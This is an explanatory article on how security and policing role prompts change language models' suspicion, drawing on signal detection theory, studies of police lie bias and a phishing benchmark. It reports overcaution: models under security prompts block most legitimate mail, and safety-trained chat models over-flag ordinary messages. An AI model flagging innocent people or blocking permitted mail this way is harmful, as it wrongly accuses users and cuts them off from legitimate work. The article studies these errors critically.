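# How Security, Policing and Fraud-Detection Roles Change a Language Model's Suspicion of Ordinary People

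## What a threat judgment is and how its errors are counted

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to answer written requests. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, many of which can also process pictures and video. Organisations use them to sort email, review payments and describe camera footage, and in this work the model often has to decide whether someone means harm. The operator usually starts by giving the model a few lines about what it is and how it should behave, which may include a job title such as security analyst, police officer or fraud investigator. The title may make the model better at telling threats from harmless cases, or it may only make the model more likely to judge people hostile, including those who are not. These two effects are easy to confuse because either can lead the model to catch more real threats.

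In an invented case, a doorbell camera records a man outside a block of flats for six minutes at ten in the evening. He looks at his phone, tries the handle once, and steps back to look up at the windows. With the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", a model's answer is that he is probably waiting for a friend to let him in. With the prompt "You are a security guard", the same model's answer is that he may be testing whether the door is locked. Only the second answer contains a threat attribution, which is the judgment that a person, or something a person did, is hostile, criminal or deceptive.

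Neither answer is plainly wrong, because both guests and burglars try door handles, and the footage may not show which he is. Testing whether the job title made the model too suspicious requires many clips where the truth is known, and a way to ensure that nothing except the title changed.

### Role name, instruction, question and setting

A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a model receives before it sees any case. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, distinguishes it from the user prompt, which contains the individual case, such as an email and a request to rate it. A role prompt, or persona, is the part of a prompt that gives the model an identity. It can be as short as "You are a/an" followed by a role, a template that Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) filled with 162 roles in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*.

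An operator who wants a guard instead of an assistant will seldom stop there. Four things in the prompt may change together:

- the role name ("You are a security guard");
- an explicit instruction to be cautious ("If in doubt, raise the alarm");
- the question ("Is this man trying to break in?" where the earlier prompt had "What is happening here?");
- the stated setting ("Burglars have entered this building three times since March").

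Any of these could make a model raise an alarm over the same clip. Litvak's example of a system prompt is "You are a security-focused email assistant. Err on the side of caution." The first sentence names a role and the second instructs caution, so if a model blocks more mail under that prompt, nobody can tell which sentence was responsible. Caution instructions also vary in force. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) studies when models refuse requests, using prompts that range from a vague "prioritize safety" to "if you are unsure whether a request is safe, refuse by default". Because the longer prompt specifies what to do in every doubtful case, a model that refuses more often under it is following an instruction rather than growing suspicious because of a job title.

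Measuring the effect of a role name requires keeping everything else the same. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, did this with requests from real conversations in which users had given a model a role, such as cardiologist. They rewrote each request with and without the role, kept the task and output rules identical, and discarded requests whose wording still hinted at the role. Only the first replies are strictly comparable, because the simulated user who continued each conversation was then responding to different answers. The role added expert depth in most of the eight models, but in all eight it lowered strict compliance with explicit rules, such as a word limit, by 17 to 30 points. So a role name and a written instruction may interfere with each other in the same prompt. For example, a model given the role of guard might follow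 a rule like "report only clear evidence" less faithfully than it would without the role.

In an older study, Zheng and colleagues gave several models 2,410 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law and medicine. None of the 162 roles they tested improved accuracy over a prompt with no role. The study measured only accuracy on factual questions, where a wrong answer doesn't accuse anyone, so it doesn't show whether a role changes how readily a model suspects people.

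The wording of the question also affects a model's answer. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether using a tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, was a wise choice. Most models said Yes too rarely. The researchers then asked whether using the tool was a mistake, so that No now meant "go ahead". In four of the 16 models tested this way, the apparent reluctance to act turned out to be almost entirely a bias toward answering No. A model with that bias would clear the man at the door if asked "Is he a threat?" and accuse him if asked "Is he harmless?". The permitted answers matter too. Gupta and Tanwisuth point out that standard evaluations often score a clarifying question as a refusal, but a model that asks whether the man lives in the building has not accused him of anything.

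The stated setting differs from the other three because it can be evidence. The base rate is the share of all cases that are real threats, and three burglaries since March are a fair reason to think it is higher than usual in that building, so some extra suspicion is correct. In principle, the right amount can be calculated exactly, and Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, checked models against it. The models judged whether a German text came from a person or an AI, and the prompt gave the base rate. An ideal judge's odds would move exactly as far as the stated odds. Models that had only been through initial training on text moved less than that, while most of the versions further trained as assistants moved more. If the same holds for people at doors, which Laubrock did not test, a true remark about local crime could make an assistant model more suspicious than the remark warrants,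 even without an assigned role.

### Counting the errors

If we know whether the person in each of many clips was hostile, we can assess a judge, human or machine, using four proportions. The hit rate, called recall in computer science, is the share of real threats that the judge flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the judge flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real threats. The base rate is the share of threats among all cases, and it doesn't depend on the judge.

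The hit rate and the false positive rate tend to rise and fall together, and psychologists have a standard way to pull them apart. Signal detection theory began with experiments on perception, in which a listener had to say whether a faint tone was present. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out its working parts. Each case gives the judge some amount of apparent evidence, and the judge says yes when that amount exceeds a threshold, the criterion. Hostile visitors look more suspicious than harmless ones on average, but both groups vary, so a plot of apparent suspicion shows two bell curves that overlap. Two numbers then describe the judge:

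d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

H is the hit rate and FA is the false positive, or "false alarm", rate. The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on the standard bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

The first measure, d' (say "d-prime"), is discriminability, the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. At zero the judge cannot tell threats from harmless cases at all. At 1.5, a judge who sees one hostile and one harmless person side by side will pick out the hostile one about 86% of the time. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means that the judge wants more evidence before flagging, and a lower value means readier flagging. (Some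 authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the meaning.)

Jury decisions illustrate the difference. Stanislaw and Todorov cite analyses in which the judge's definition of reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they distinguished guilty defendants from innocent ones. Researchers have also used the same two formulas to score split-second judgments about people. In *Psychological impact of mass violence depends on affective tone of media content*, c measures a participant's tendency to choose "shoot" whether or not the target on the screen holds a gun. Gupta and Tanwisuth applied the method to language models, treating a harmful request as the threat and a refusal as the alarm, and found that system prompts mainly change c.

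The formulas assume that both curves are normal and equally wide. If they aren't, d' shifts somewhat whenever the threshold does, even if the judge is no better or worse at the task. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested whether the widths were equal in three language models answering factual questions, and found that they were unequal in all 42 conditions. A small difference in d' between two prompts is therefore weak evidence that discrimination changed, especially if c also changed a lot. When a judge flags every threat or no harmless case, z is infinite, so researchers usually adjust the counts slightly before calculating.

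### An example with 100,000 people

In a made-up example, the model at the door has a d' of 1.5 under both prompts, and c is 0.3 when it is an assistant and −0.5 when it is a guard. The role therefore changes only the model's readiness to flag. Rearranging the formulas gives z(H) = d'/2 − c and z(FA) = −d'/2 − c. For the assistant, z(H) is 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45 and z(FA) is −0.75 − 0.3 = −1.05, so the hit rate is 67% and the false-alarm rate is 15%. For the guard, z(H) is 1.25 and z(FA) is −0.25, so the rates are 89% and 40%.

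Now let 100,000 people come to the door over some period, 100 of them hostile.

| | Assistant (c = 0.3) | Guard (c = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 67% | 89% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 40% |
| Hostile people flagged, of 100 | 67 | 89 |
| Innocent people flagged, of 99,900 | about 14,700 | about 40,100 |
| Precision | about 1 in 220 | about 1 in 450 |

The guard catches 22 more hostile people than the assistant but also flags about 25,400 more innocent ones, which is over 1,100 for each extra catch. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on the base rate and on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Even at the assistant's stricter setting, nearly everyone the model flags is innocent, because hostile people are a tiny share of those who come to the door.

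Calculations for real screening programmes give similar ratios. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers 10,000 employees of whom 10 are spies, the same base rate of 1 in 1,000. A lie detector better than any the Council expected to see in the field, with its threshold set to catch 80% of the spies, would accuse about 200 innocent employees for every spy it caught. If the same test were given to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who failed it would be guilty, depending on the threshold. Axelsson (1999) similarly argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that, on reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in the performance of software that watches computer systems for intruders.

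Precision on a test set can mislead for this reason. If half the clips showed burglars, the guard's precision would be 69% and the assistant's 82%, and both would seem usable.

### Why accuracy or recall alone is not enough

Accuracy, the share of all judgments that are correct, can be misleading. Among the 100,000 visitors, a model that never flagged anybody would be 99.9% accurate despite missing every threat. Experimenters often avoid this problem by testing on equal numbers of threats and harmless cases, but accuracy then hides the increase in false positives. On such a test the assistant scores 76% and the guard 75%, a difference of less than two points, although the guard's false positive rate is nearly three times the assistant's. With c at −0.3, the guard would match the assistant's accuracy exactly and still flag 33% of harmless people, compared with the assistant's 15%.

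Real models with nearly equal accuracy can make opposite errors. Dong and colleagues compared two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, on a benchmark that tests whether a model knows when to call an outside tool. The models' balanced accuracies (the average of accuracy on cases that need the tool and accuracy on cases that don't) were 0.65 and 0.64. One model rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it on most examples, including many that didn't need it.

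Recall alone is no better, because it doesn't show whether a model has lowered its threshold or become better at telling burglars from guests. The guard raises its recall from 67% to 89% by lowering its threshold. A model whose d' had risen to 2.3 could reach the same 89% with its false positive rate still at 15%, so it would wrongly flag no more guests than before. Litvak found that most related benchmarks on fraud and abuse report recall or accuracy without a false positive rate.

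The false positive rate is also not enough by itself. If it rises from 15% to 40% under a new role while the hit rate stays at 67%, d' falls from 1.5 to 0.7, which means the model has become worse at telling burglars from innocent people. Raising its threshold would spare some of the innocent people but miss more burglars, and it would not correct the confusion between the two that caused the errors.

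## Why a security role could raise suspicion

The sentence "You are a security guard" gives a model no information about the man at the door, so it can only change the model's judgment of him indirectly. There are at least four plausible ways this could happen. The role may imply that threats are common, or that missing a threat is worse than raising a false alarm. The model may imitate how security professionals write and judge. Or safety training may already have made the model cautious, and the role may add to that caution.

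### What each explanation predicts

A model given a security role could assume that wrongdoing is more common where it works, since buildings with guards tend to face more threats. It could also infer that missing a threat is a worse mistake than suspecting an innocent person, because a guard who lets a burglar in has failed at the job, while a guard who questions a guest has only been rude. Both inferences lower the amount of evidence the model needs to raise the alarm, so we can't tell them apart just by looking at whether it does.

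Some arithmetic shows how to separate them. Suppose that a burglar is ten times as likely as a guest to behave like the man in the clip. If 1 visitor in 1,000 is a burglar, the odds start at 1 to 999 and the clip raises them to 10 to 999, a probability of about 1%. A judge who wants to keep the total harm low should raise the alarm when the probability of a threat exceeds

t = C(FA) / (C(FA) + C(miss))

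C(FA) is the harm done by a false alarm and C(miss) is the harm done by a miss. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, t is 1/5, or 20%, and the judge leaves the man alone. If the role makes the model assume that 1 visitor in 20 is a burglar, the same clip gives odds of 10 to 19, a probability of 34%, and the model raises the alarm. If the role instead doesn't change the base rate but makes a miss seem 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the probability is still 1%, but t falls to 0.5% and the model again raises the alarm.

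An experimenter should ask the model for a probability as well as a verdict. If a security role raises the base rate the model assumes, a model prompted as a guard will give higher probabilities than one prompted as an assistant, and the gap should shrink when both prompts state the true base rate. If the role instead changes how bad each kind of error seems, the two will give similar probabilities, but the guard will flag people at a lower probability. That gap should shrink when both prompts say how bad each error is. Neither explanation predicts a change in d', which measures how well the model tells real threats from harmless cases.

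The imitation explanation is that language models learn by predicting text, so a role prompt may lead a model to write what a person in that role would plausibly write, including that person's judgments. If so, the role should change the reasons the model gives and the kinds of people it flags, as well as how many it flags. Two job titles with the same duties could have different effects if the professions have different reputations. Some of the effect should remain even when the prompt states the base rate and the consequences of each kind of error. Sensitivity (d') could rise or fall, depending on whether people in the profession attend to good evidence.

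Safety training may explain the effect. After a chat model has learned from text, developers train it to avoid causing harm, which may make it cautious about anything that sounds dangerous. A security role would then make every case sound dangerous. If so, the effect should be largest in models that flag too much even without a role, and small in versions of those models from before safety training. Any mention of danger should also raise suspicion about as much as a job title does.

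More than one of these explanations could be true of the same model. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that system prompts mainly move the threshold, but this fits the base-rate, cost and safety-training explanations about equally well, so it can't be used to choose between them.

### Investigator bias in people

If models imitate security professionals, it matters whether those professionals are more suspicious than other people. Psychologists have mostly studied this by asking police officers to judge whether people are lying. In *He's Guilty!*, Meissner and Kassin (2002) showed videos of suspects to 44 police investigators from Florida and Ontario, 20 untrained students, and 20 students trained in interrogation techniques. Each participant watched eight men deny a crime, four guilty and four innocent, and judged whether each was lying. The investigators knew only that between a quarter and three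 quarters of the suspects were lying.

The investigators Meissner and Kassin tested were no more accurate than the students at telling liars from truth-tellers, but they were more confident. Training and experience made people more likely to answer that a suspect was lying, which Meissner and Kassin called investigator bias. In signal detection terms, training and experience shifted the criterion without changing discriminability.

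The experiment was small, with eight suspects per video and 20 students per group. Meissner and Kassin also pooled earlier experiments that had a control group and reported accuracy separately for lies and truths. According to Masip, Alonso and colleagues in *Generalized Communicative Suspicion (GCS) Among Police Officers*, this meta-analysis found that both professional experience and training produced a lie bias, a tendency to judge statements false whether or not they were true, without significantly improving the ability to tell lies from truths. They also list experiments by Köhnken, by Vrij, and by Vrij and Mann that found no such bias among officers, so the bias is a tendency across studies that not every group of police shows.

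*I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One* (Kassin, Meissner and Norwick, 2005), a follow-up study, used confessions to test whether officers were biased toward seeing lies or toward seeing guilt. Videos of denials can't separate the two, because anyone who thinks a denial is a lie also thinks the suspect is guilty. The researchers recorded prison inmates, each of whom confessed to the crime that had put him in prison and also invented a confession to a crime that another inmate had committed. The researchers then played ten confessions, half of them false, to 57 investigators and 61 students. Officers biased toward seeing lies should tend to reject confessions, while those biased toward seeing guilt should tend to accept them.

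Police and students believed true confessions about equally often (64% and 63%), but police believed 67% of the false ones and students 46%. If "guilty" is treated as the flag, these average rates show that the officers in this experiment were readier to find guilt, with a criterion of about −0.4 against −0.1 for the students. The officers were also worse at telling true confessions from false ones, with a d' of about −0.1 against 0.4. Officers with more years of service believed more of the false confessions, as did those with special training in interviewing or detecting deception.

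Real confessions are mostly true, however, so the officers may reasonably have expected the same of the taped confessions, only half of which were true. Kassin and colleagues tested this by telling 20 new officers and 21 new students that exactly half of the confessions were true. Police then judged 51.5% to be true, compared with 65.4% in the first experiment, and their share no longer differed significantly from the students'. Their accuracy was still no better than chance, and they were still more confident than the students. These results fit the base-rate explanation, which predicts that stating the base rate would remove the bias without improving accuracy. But officers who knew that five of the ten confessions were false could have aimed to judge five true and five false without becoming any less suspicious.

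In 2005, Masip and colleagues in Spain studied whether police suspicion is a lasting trait. They gave 152 students, 89 recruits and 88 experienced officers a questionnaire about general distrust, with items such as "Most people are basically honest". The experienced officers, who had served for 18 years on average, were more distrustful than the recruits, who were no more distrustful than the students. This suggests that the job makes people suspicious rather than attracting suspicious people, although the experienced officers were also older.

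Masip, Alonso and colleagues (2016), in *Experienced and novice officers' Generalized Communication Suspicion and veracity judgments*, again found that novices resembled civilians in general suspicion, and in confidence as well. But novices judged filmed statements about a theft to be lies roughly as often as veterans did, and they scored as high as veterans on a separate questionnaire about suspicion in police situations.

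In *Examining police officers' response bias in judging veracity*, Masip and Herrero (2017) had police officers and students judge written stories, without faces or voices. In each story, someone denied a misdeed, with one piece of evidence for the denial and one against. When the stories were about police matters, such as arson or murder, officers judged the person to be lying 38% of the time and students 32%. When they were about private matters, such as infidelity, the groups did not differ. The stories had no correct answer, so the study can't show that the officers were wrong. No group judged more than half of the denials to be lies. People ordinarily have a truth bias, which means they tend to judge statements true whether or not they are. Truth-default theory treats this as the normal state of communication. The officers still had this bias when judging the police stories, but it was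 weaker than the students'.

Masip and Herrero say that their result fits adaptive lie detector theory, which holds that people who can't tell from a statement whether it is true make an informed guess from what they know about the setting. Officers hear more lies than civilians do, but mainly at work, so the theory predicts that they will be less trusting there. If this is right, much of what looks like a suspicious temperament is a belief about how often people lie. A model that imitated an officer would then apply a belief formed in police interviews to doorbell footage or expense claims, where it may be badly wrong.

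A model that imitates people in security roles could also pick up their mistaken ideas about evidence. Kassin and colleagues note that a leading interrogation manual recommends watching for averted eyes, slouching and grooming gestures, none of which reliably distinguishes liars from honest people. *From Caller to Suspect* (Bean, Wulff and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer American police course called "Is the Caller the Killer?", which treats details of an emergency call, such as opening with "hello", as signs of guilt. Researchers have repeatedly failed to replicate the one study that supports the course.

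In their own experiments, Bean and colleagues played emergency calls to members of the public and to police officers. Listeners were more suspicious of callers who seemed less emotional or less urgent, though people who have just witnessed something terrible may sound numb. When the script was the same, police, but not the public, also found male callers more suspicious than female ones. In one case, Thomas Perez falsely confessed to killing his father after a dispatcher felt that "something was off" about his call. His father turned up alive days later. A model that had learned these habits would flag calm people, or men, more often.

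### From officers to models

These results might not carry over to language models. General distrust seems to grow over years of interviewing suspects, and a model given a job title just before its first case has no such experience. The results for novices weaken this argument somewhat, because many of them had been officers for less than a year. But unlike a model, they had chosen the profession and were studying it at a police academy.

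Comparisons between police officers and students also can't isolate the effect of the role as well as a prompt experiment can. People aren't randomly assigned to become officers, and the officers in these studies differed from the students in age and sex. A researcher can give the same model either role for the same case, so a model might show no effect even where officers and students clearly differ.

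Officers and models also receive different evidence. In Kassin and colleagues' study, officers who watched the confessions on video had a false alarm rate of 74%, compared with 61% for those who only heard them. A model that reads emails or payment records has no faces to misinterpret. However, its training data may include a great deal about police officers, including work by their critics and quite possibly the research on investigator bias. It is hard to guess whether the prompt "You are a police officer" would make a model act like a careful detective or a reckless one, and the answer may depend on the model.

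People and models can differ greatly even when they read the same words. Okatsu, Takada and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication*, collected 100 hard-to-interpret messages from chat groups connected with cybercrime. Three graduate students and two language models explained what each message meant, and other students compared the explanations with a reference that a security expert had reviewed. With 20 messages of conversation on either side, the students matched the reference on about 5 messages out of 100 on average, and the larger model on 58. (The students were working in Japanese on English slang, which probably hurt them.)

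In this July 2026 study, Okatsu and colleagues chose not to tell the models that they were cybersecurity analysts or law enforcement investigators. They wanted to test general ability, and they were concerned that such a persona might lead a model to read ambiguous expressions as criminal, which would increase false positives and attribute malice to people who had none. Their choice shows that researchers who work with such messages take this risk seriously, but they did not test for the effect, since they never ran the models with a security persona. With the neutral prompt, the models often made the opposite mistake, taking a coded phrase literally and missing the crime.

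Some evidence suggests that a model can adopt the threshold for harm of a person described to it. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which Yao, Foo and Binnewies gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the psychological traits of individual users before it judged whether messages were abusive. The model could judge the same message safe for one user and harmful for another, and it judged more messages harmful when the profile described a vulnerable person. But the prompts also included decision rules derived from data, so the model had much more information than a job title would provide.

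### Caution learned in training

The safety-training explanation requires that some models lean toward flagging before anyone gives them a role. In an April 2026 survey of abuse detection, Kath and colleagues report a finding of this kind from *LLM Sensitivity Challenges in Abusive Language Detection*, which Zhang, Hangya and Fraser presented in January 2025. That paper compared models trained in different ways.

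Flan-T5 and OPT-IML are instruction-tuned, meaning their developers trained them on many written tasks paired with correct answers. These models applied the label "abusive" too rarely. LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5, which had also gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, applied it too often. In that method, people compare a model's answers, and training then favours the kind they prefer. Both patterns held across several datasets and prompt wordings.

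Zhang and colleagues attribute the under-prediction to training data in which most examples were not abusive, and the over-prediction to human feedback that rewarded caution. The first explanation is the base-rate idea again, but here the model learned its assumption in training instead of taking it from a role. The second is plausible but harder to establish, because the four models come from different developers and differ in many ways besides human feedback. A stronger test would compare a single model before and after training on human feedback.

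All four models date from 2022 or 2023, so an operator can't use the finding to judge whether a current model flags too much or too little. It does show that two models may start on opposite sides of the right threshold. A role that lowered the threshold by the same amount in both could improve the model that flags too little and make the other worse. The explanation also requires that a role amplify a model's existing caution, which a comparison of models without roles can't test.

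### The case for fewer false alarms

A security role could increase false alarms under all four explanations, but there is also a reasonable argument that it should reduce them. Experienced professionals know what harmless activity looks like. A security analyst has seen many clumsy but genuine password-reset emails, and a fraud investigator knows that people make odd purchases when they travel. If a role leads a model to use this knowledge, the model may clear cases that an ordinary assistant would flag.

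Knowledge helps with some of these tasks. When the students in Okatsu and colleagues' study could read a channel's whole history, search the web and consult a language model, their average rose from about 5 correct interpretations to 63. One message asked how many "djs" were left, meaning David Jones, an Australian department store. Someone who didn't know that could easily mistake the abbreviation for criminal slang. Training can also help people judge honesty. Masip and colleagues describe an experiment by Porter, Woodworth and Birt in which training made Canadian parole officers and students better at recognizing both true statements and lies.

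It is harder to say whether a job title gives a model access to knowledge that it would not otherwise use. Ji and colleagues found that roles added expert depth to most models' answers, which supports the idea, but Zheng and colleagues found no gain in accuracy on factual questions. The research on police also gives reason for doubt, since professionals gained confidence without gaining accuracy. That may be because demeanour contains little useful evidence to learn from, in which case the research is less relevant to judging email headers or bank transfers.

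A security role could also make a model both more knowledgeable and more suspicious. In the doorbell example, the assistant had a d' of 1.5 and a criterion of 0.3. If the guard's expertise raised d' to 2.0 and its criterion fell to 0.05, it would flag the same share of innocent visitors as the assistant but catch 83% of the hostile ones, compared with the assistant's 67%. If the criterion fell any further, the guard would flag a larger share of innocent visitors than the assistant did, even though it was better at telling guests from burglars.

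## The phishing experiment: eleven models under different role prompts

Phishing emails are meant to trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. They suit an experiment on suspicion because the researcher knows which emails are phishing and can show the same emails to a model under different prompts. In March 2026, Litvak did this with 11 language models, ten prompts and 2,000 emails, for a total of 220,000 judgments.

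### The emails

In the PhishNChips benchmark, the model is an email agent that decides whether to proceed with the link in a message. It answers 1 to proceed or 0 to stop, and a 0 counts as a blocked email. Most of the models were fast, cheap ones that a company might use to sort mail, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

Half of the 2,000 emails were phishing. Litvak took their links from PhishTank and OpenPhish, two public lists of real phishing sites, and had Gemini 3 Flash, which was also one of the 11 models tested, write the text around them. The other half were artificial receipts, newsletters, calendar invitations and similar messages. The rules for writing them prohibited urgent language and requests for passwords or account verification.

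Real inboxes contain harmless emails that break those rules, such as a password reset the user asked for, and a model is especially likely to block these by mistake. But the models had less information than a real mail filter, which can check whether the sender's address is genuine. They also couldn't see the recipient's earlier mail, which *User-Centric Phishing Detection* (2026) supplies to a model to reduce false positives. So the false positive rates in PhishNChips could be either too low or too high for real mail.

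### Six general prompts

Six of the ten prompts describe an assistant's job or attitude without naming specific evidence to check. The table gives the average results over all 11 models. Its last two columns show discriminability (d') and threshold (c), calculated from those averages.

| Prompt | Key words | Phishing let through | Legitimate mail blocked | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | "AI assistant for email management" | 43% | 23% | 0.92 | 0.28 |
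| Security first | "security-focused email assistant"; "err on the side of caution" | 7% | 57% | 1.30 | −0.83 |
| Balanced | "productivity assistant"; "identifying safe links vs phishing" | 30% | 30% | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| Trust context | "workplace assistant"; "colleagues routinely share documents" | 37% | 32% | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| Helpful | "helpful assistant"; "Avoid being overly restrictive" | 40% | 36% | 0.61 | 0.05 |
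| Efficiency first | "executive assistant"; "Don't waste time on excessive verification" | 55% | 26% | 0.52 | 0.38 |

Under the security prompt, the models caught far more phishing than under the baseline, but they also blocked more than half of the legitimate mail. Their threshold for flagging an email was 1.1 standard deviations lower, a larger shift than the one between the assistant and the guard in the doorbell example. Average accuracy was still nearly the same, at 67% under the baseline and 68% under the security prompt, because the test used equal numbers of phishing and legitimate emails and the additional phishing caught was almost offset by the additional legitimate mail blocked.

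The models blocked more legitimate mail under all five of the other prompts than under the baseline, including the helpful prompt, which warned them against being too restrictive. Under the efficiency prompt, they let through more phishing and blocked slightly more legitimate mail. The rise in false positives is therefore not unique to security roles, and if researchers had compared only the security prompt with the baseline, they might have attributed to the role an effect that longer prompts have in general.

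The rise in d' from 0.92 to 1.30 suggests that the security prompt also made the models somewhat better at telling phishing from legitimate mail. This improvement is less certain than the shift in threshold, because the rates are averages over models. If two models each have a d' of 1.5, but one has a c of 1 and the other a c of −1, their average hit rate is 68% and their average false positive rate is 32%, which gives a d' of only 0.94. Averaging models with different thresholds makes d' look too low, so the baseline's d' could be lower merely because the models' thresholds were further apart under the baseline. The formulas also assume equally wide curves, which was not true of the language models Cacioli tested.

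Phishing makes up half the emails in this test but very little of real mail. If 1% of emails were phishing, there would be 100 phishing emails in every 10,000. At the average rates, the security prompt would block 93 of these and about 5,640 legitimate emails, so 1 in 62 blocked emails would be phishing. The baseline would block 57 phishing emails and about 2,280 legitimate ones, so 1 in 41 blocked emails would be phishing. Switching from the baseline to the security prompt would stop 36 more phishing emails, but for each of them it would also block about 94 more legitimate emails.

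### Which words were responsible

The experiment never tested the security role without an added instruction, and the user prompts also differed between conditions. In the security condition, the user asked the model to evaluate whether the email "could be a phishing attempt", while in another the user mentioned that their boss was waiting for something important. The user ended with "Should I click?" in the baseline and balanced conditions, but asked for a decision to proceed or not in the other four. Some of the extra blocking in those four conditions could come from that change.

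The baseline and balanced prompts are the most similar, since they ask the same question in nearly the same words. The balanced prompt raised the hit rate from 57% to 70% and the false positive rate from 23% to 30%. It gave the model the role of "productivity assistant" and, unlike the baseline, mentioned phishing. The mention of phishing seems a more likely cause than the role, which doesn't sound suspicious, but the experiment can't show which was responsible.

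Litvak ran a further test on two Gemini models to separate the effect of the system prompt from that of the user prompt. Each prompt was either neutral or security-oriented, which gives four combinations. The table shows the share of phishing emails the models caught.

| Where the security wording appeared | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| In neither prompt | 45.1% | 52.8% |
| Only in the user prompt | 71.1% | 67.4% |
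| Only in the system prompt | 97.8% | 98.5% |
| In both prompts | 93.1% | 85.7% |

The security system prompt raised recall by 32 points on Gemini 3 Flash and by 37 on Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged over the two user prompts. The security user prompt, averaged the same way, raised it by only 0.9 and 10.6 points. Litvak concludes that the framing of the system prompt matters much more than the wording of the task.

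The 0.9-point average combines two large effects that nearly cancel. On Gemini 3 Flash, security wording in the user prompt raised recall by 14.6 points when the system prompt was neutral and lowered it by 12.8 points when the system prompt was already about security. It is odd that the model caught less phishing with two warnings than with one. Perhaps asking it to evaluate an email leads it to consider reasons to trust the email as well as reasons to doubt it. Whatever the reason, the effect of a security system prompt depends on what the user prompt says, so a single number can't describe it.

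This test varied the tone of the whole system prompt, so it doesn't separate the effect of the role name from that of the instruction. The results also give recall but no false positive rate.

*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about the role name. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 on 180 safe emails and 20 phishing ones, and began every prompt with "You are an email security analyst". When the prompt added only a request to classify the email, precision was between 71% and 84%, which implies that the models flagged only about 2% to 4% of the safe emails. When it also listed five warning signs, such as an urgent tone and irregular grammar, precision fell for all three models, including from 71% to 34% for Grok-3.

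A model with a security job title can have a low false positive rate, and in this study the added instructions did more harm than the title could have. (An FBI persona also made no detectable difference in a lie-detection experiment discussed later.) The numbers are rough, though. One reported recall, 87.5%, would mean catching 17.5 of the 20 phishing emails. Hasan and colleagues also did not test a prompt without the role, and their emails were not those in PhishNChips, so the title may still have a small effect.

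### Prompts that name a signal

Litvak suspected that vague advice such as "be cautious" was causing many of the false positives, so wrote prompts that told the model what to check. A phishing email often comes from one domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) and links to another. The simplest new prompt told an "email security assistant" to base its decision primarily on whether the sender's domain and the link's domain were consistent. A variant also warned it not to trust the email's content, since good phishing imitates ordinary work messages.

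On the benchmark, these prompts worked very well for most models. Under the security-first prompt, GPT-4o-mini had caught over 99% of phishing but blocked about 83% of legitimate mail. With the domain check, it caught 93.7% and blocked 3.8%, for a d' of 3.3. GPT-5.2 had averaged 94.7% recall and a 51.7% false positive rate over the six general prompts. With the variant, its recall was 93.4% and its false positive rate was 2.0%. Both prompts open with a security role, so a model given that role clearly doesn't have to block most legitimate mail, at least when the prompt also supplies a test that works.

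Another variant kept the role and the domain check but told the model to "Lean toward blocking" because "A missed phishing email is worse than a false positive". If models adjust their thresholds to the harm each error does, they should block more legitimate mail under this instruction. DeepSeek v3.2 blocked 25% of legitimate mail with the simple domain check and 90% with this variant. Grok 4.1 Fast's false positive rate rose only from 1.1% to 5.0%, and its recall rose to 96.7%.

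To rank combinations of model and prompt, Litvak devised a score called Safetility:

Safetility = recall² × 1 / (1 + (false positive rate / 0.10)⁵)

The fraction is close to 1 when the false positive rate is well below 10%, one half at 10%, and close to 0 well above it. A model with 90% recall scores 79% if it blocks 5% of legitimate mail and 2.5% if it blocks 20%. None of the six general prompts averaged above 0.5%. Only 4 of the 110 combinations scored above 85%, and all four used the prompts with a domain check. Grok 4.1 Fast with the "Lean toward blocking" prompt scored highest, at 90.7%.

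Safetility is a better guide than recall alone, but the 10% limit is a choice, and the formula doesn't account for how common phishing is. If 1% of mail were phishing, only about 1 in 6 of the emails blocked by the top-scoring combination would be phishing. Whether that is good enough depends on what happens to blocked emails, since people can quickly recover a legitimate email from a spam folder but may lose it permanently if it is deleted.

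A more serious problem is that the domain check suited the test emails unusually well. The sender's domain matched the link's in 98.4% of the legitimate ones. The domains match less often in ordinary mail, because colleagues share Google Docs, invitations link to Zoom, and newsletters link to other people's articles. Litvak therefore generated 100 more legitimate emails in which the domains differed. With the simple domain check, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% of them and Grok 4.1 Fast blocked 89%, compared with 3.8% and 1.1% of the original legitimate emails.

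If GPT-4o-mini caught as much phishing as before, its d' on such mail would be about 0.95 instead of 3.3. The prompt had given the model a rule that happened to separate the two halves of the benchmark, without making it much better at recognising bad intentions. If a quarter of an office's legitimate mail linked to outside services, GPT-4o-mini would block about 21% of all the office's legitimate mail, mostly affecting people who had shared a document in the normal way.

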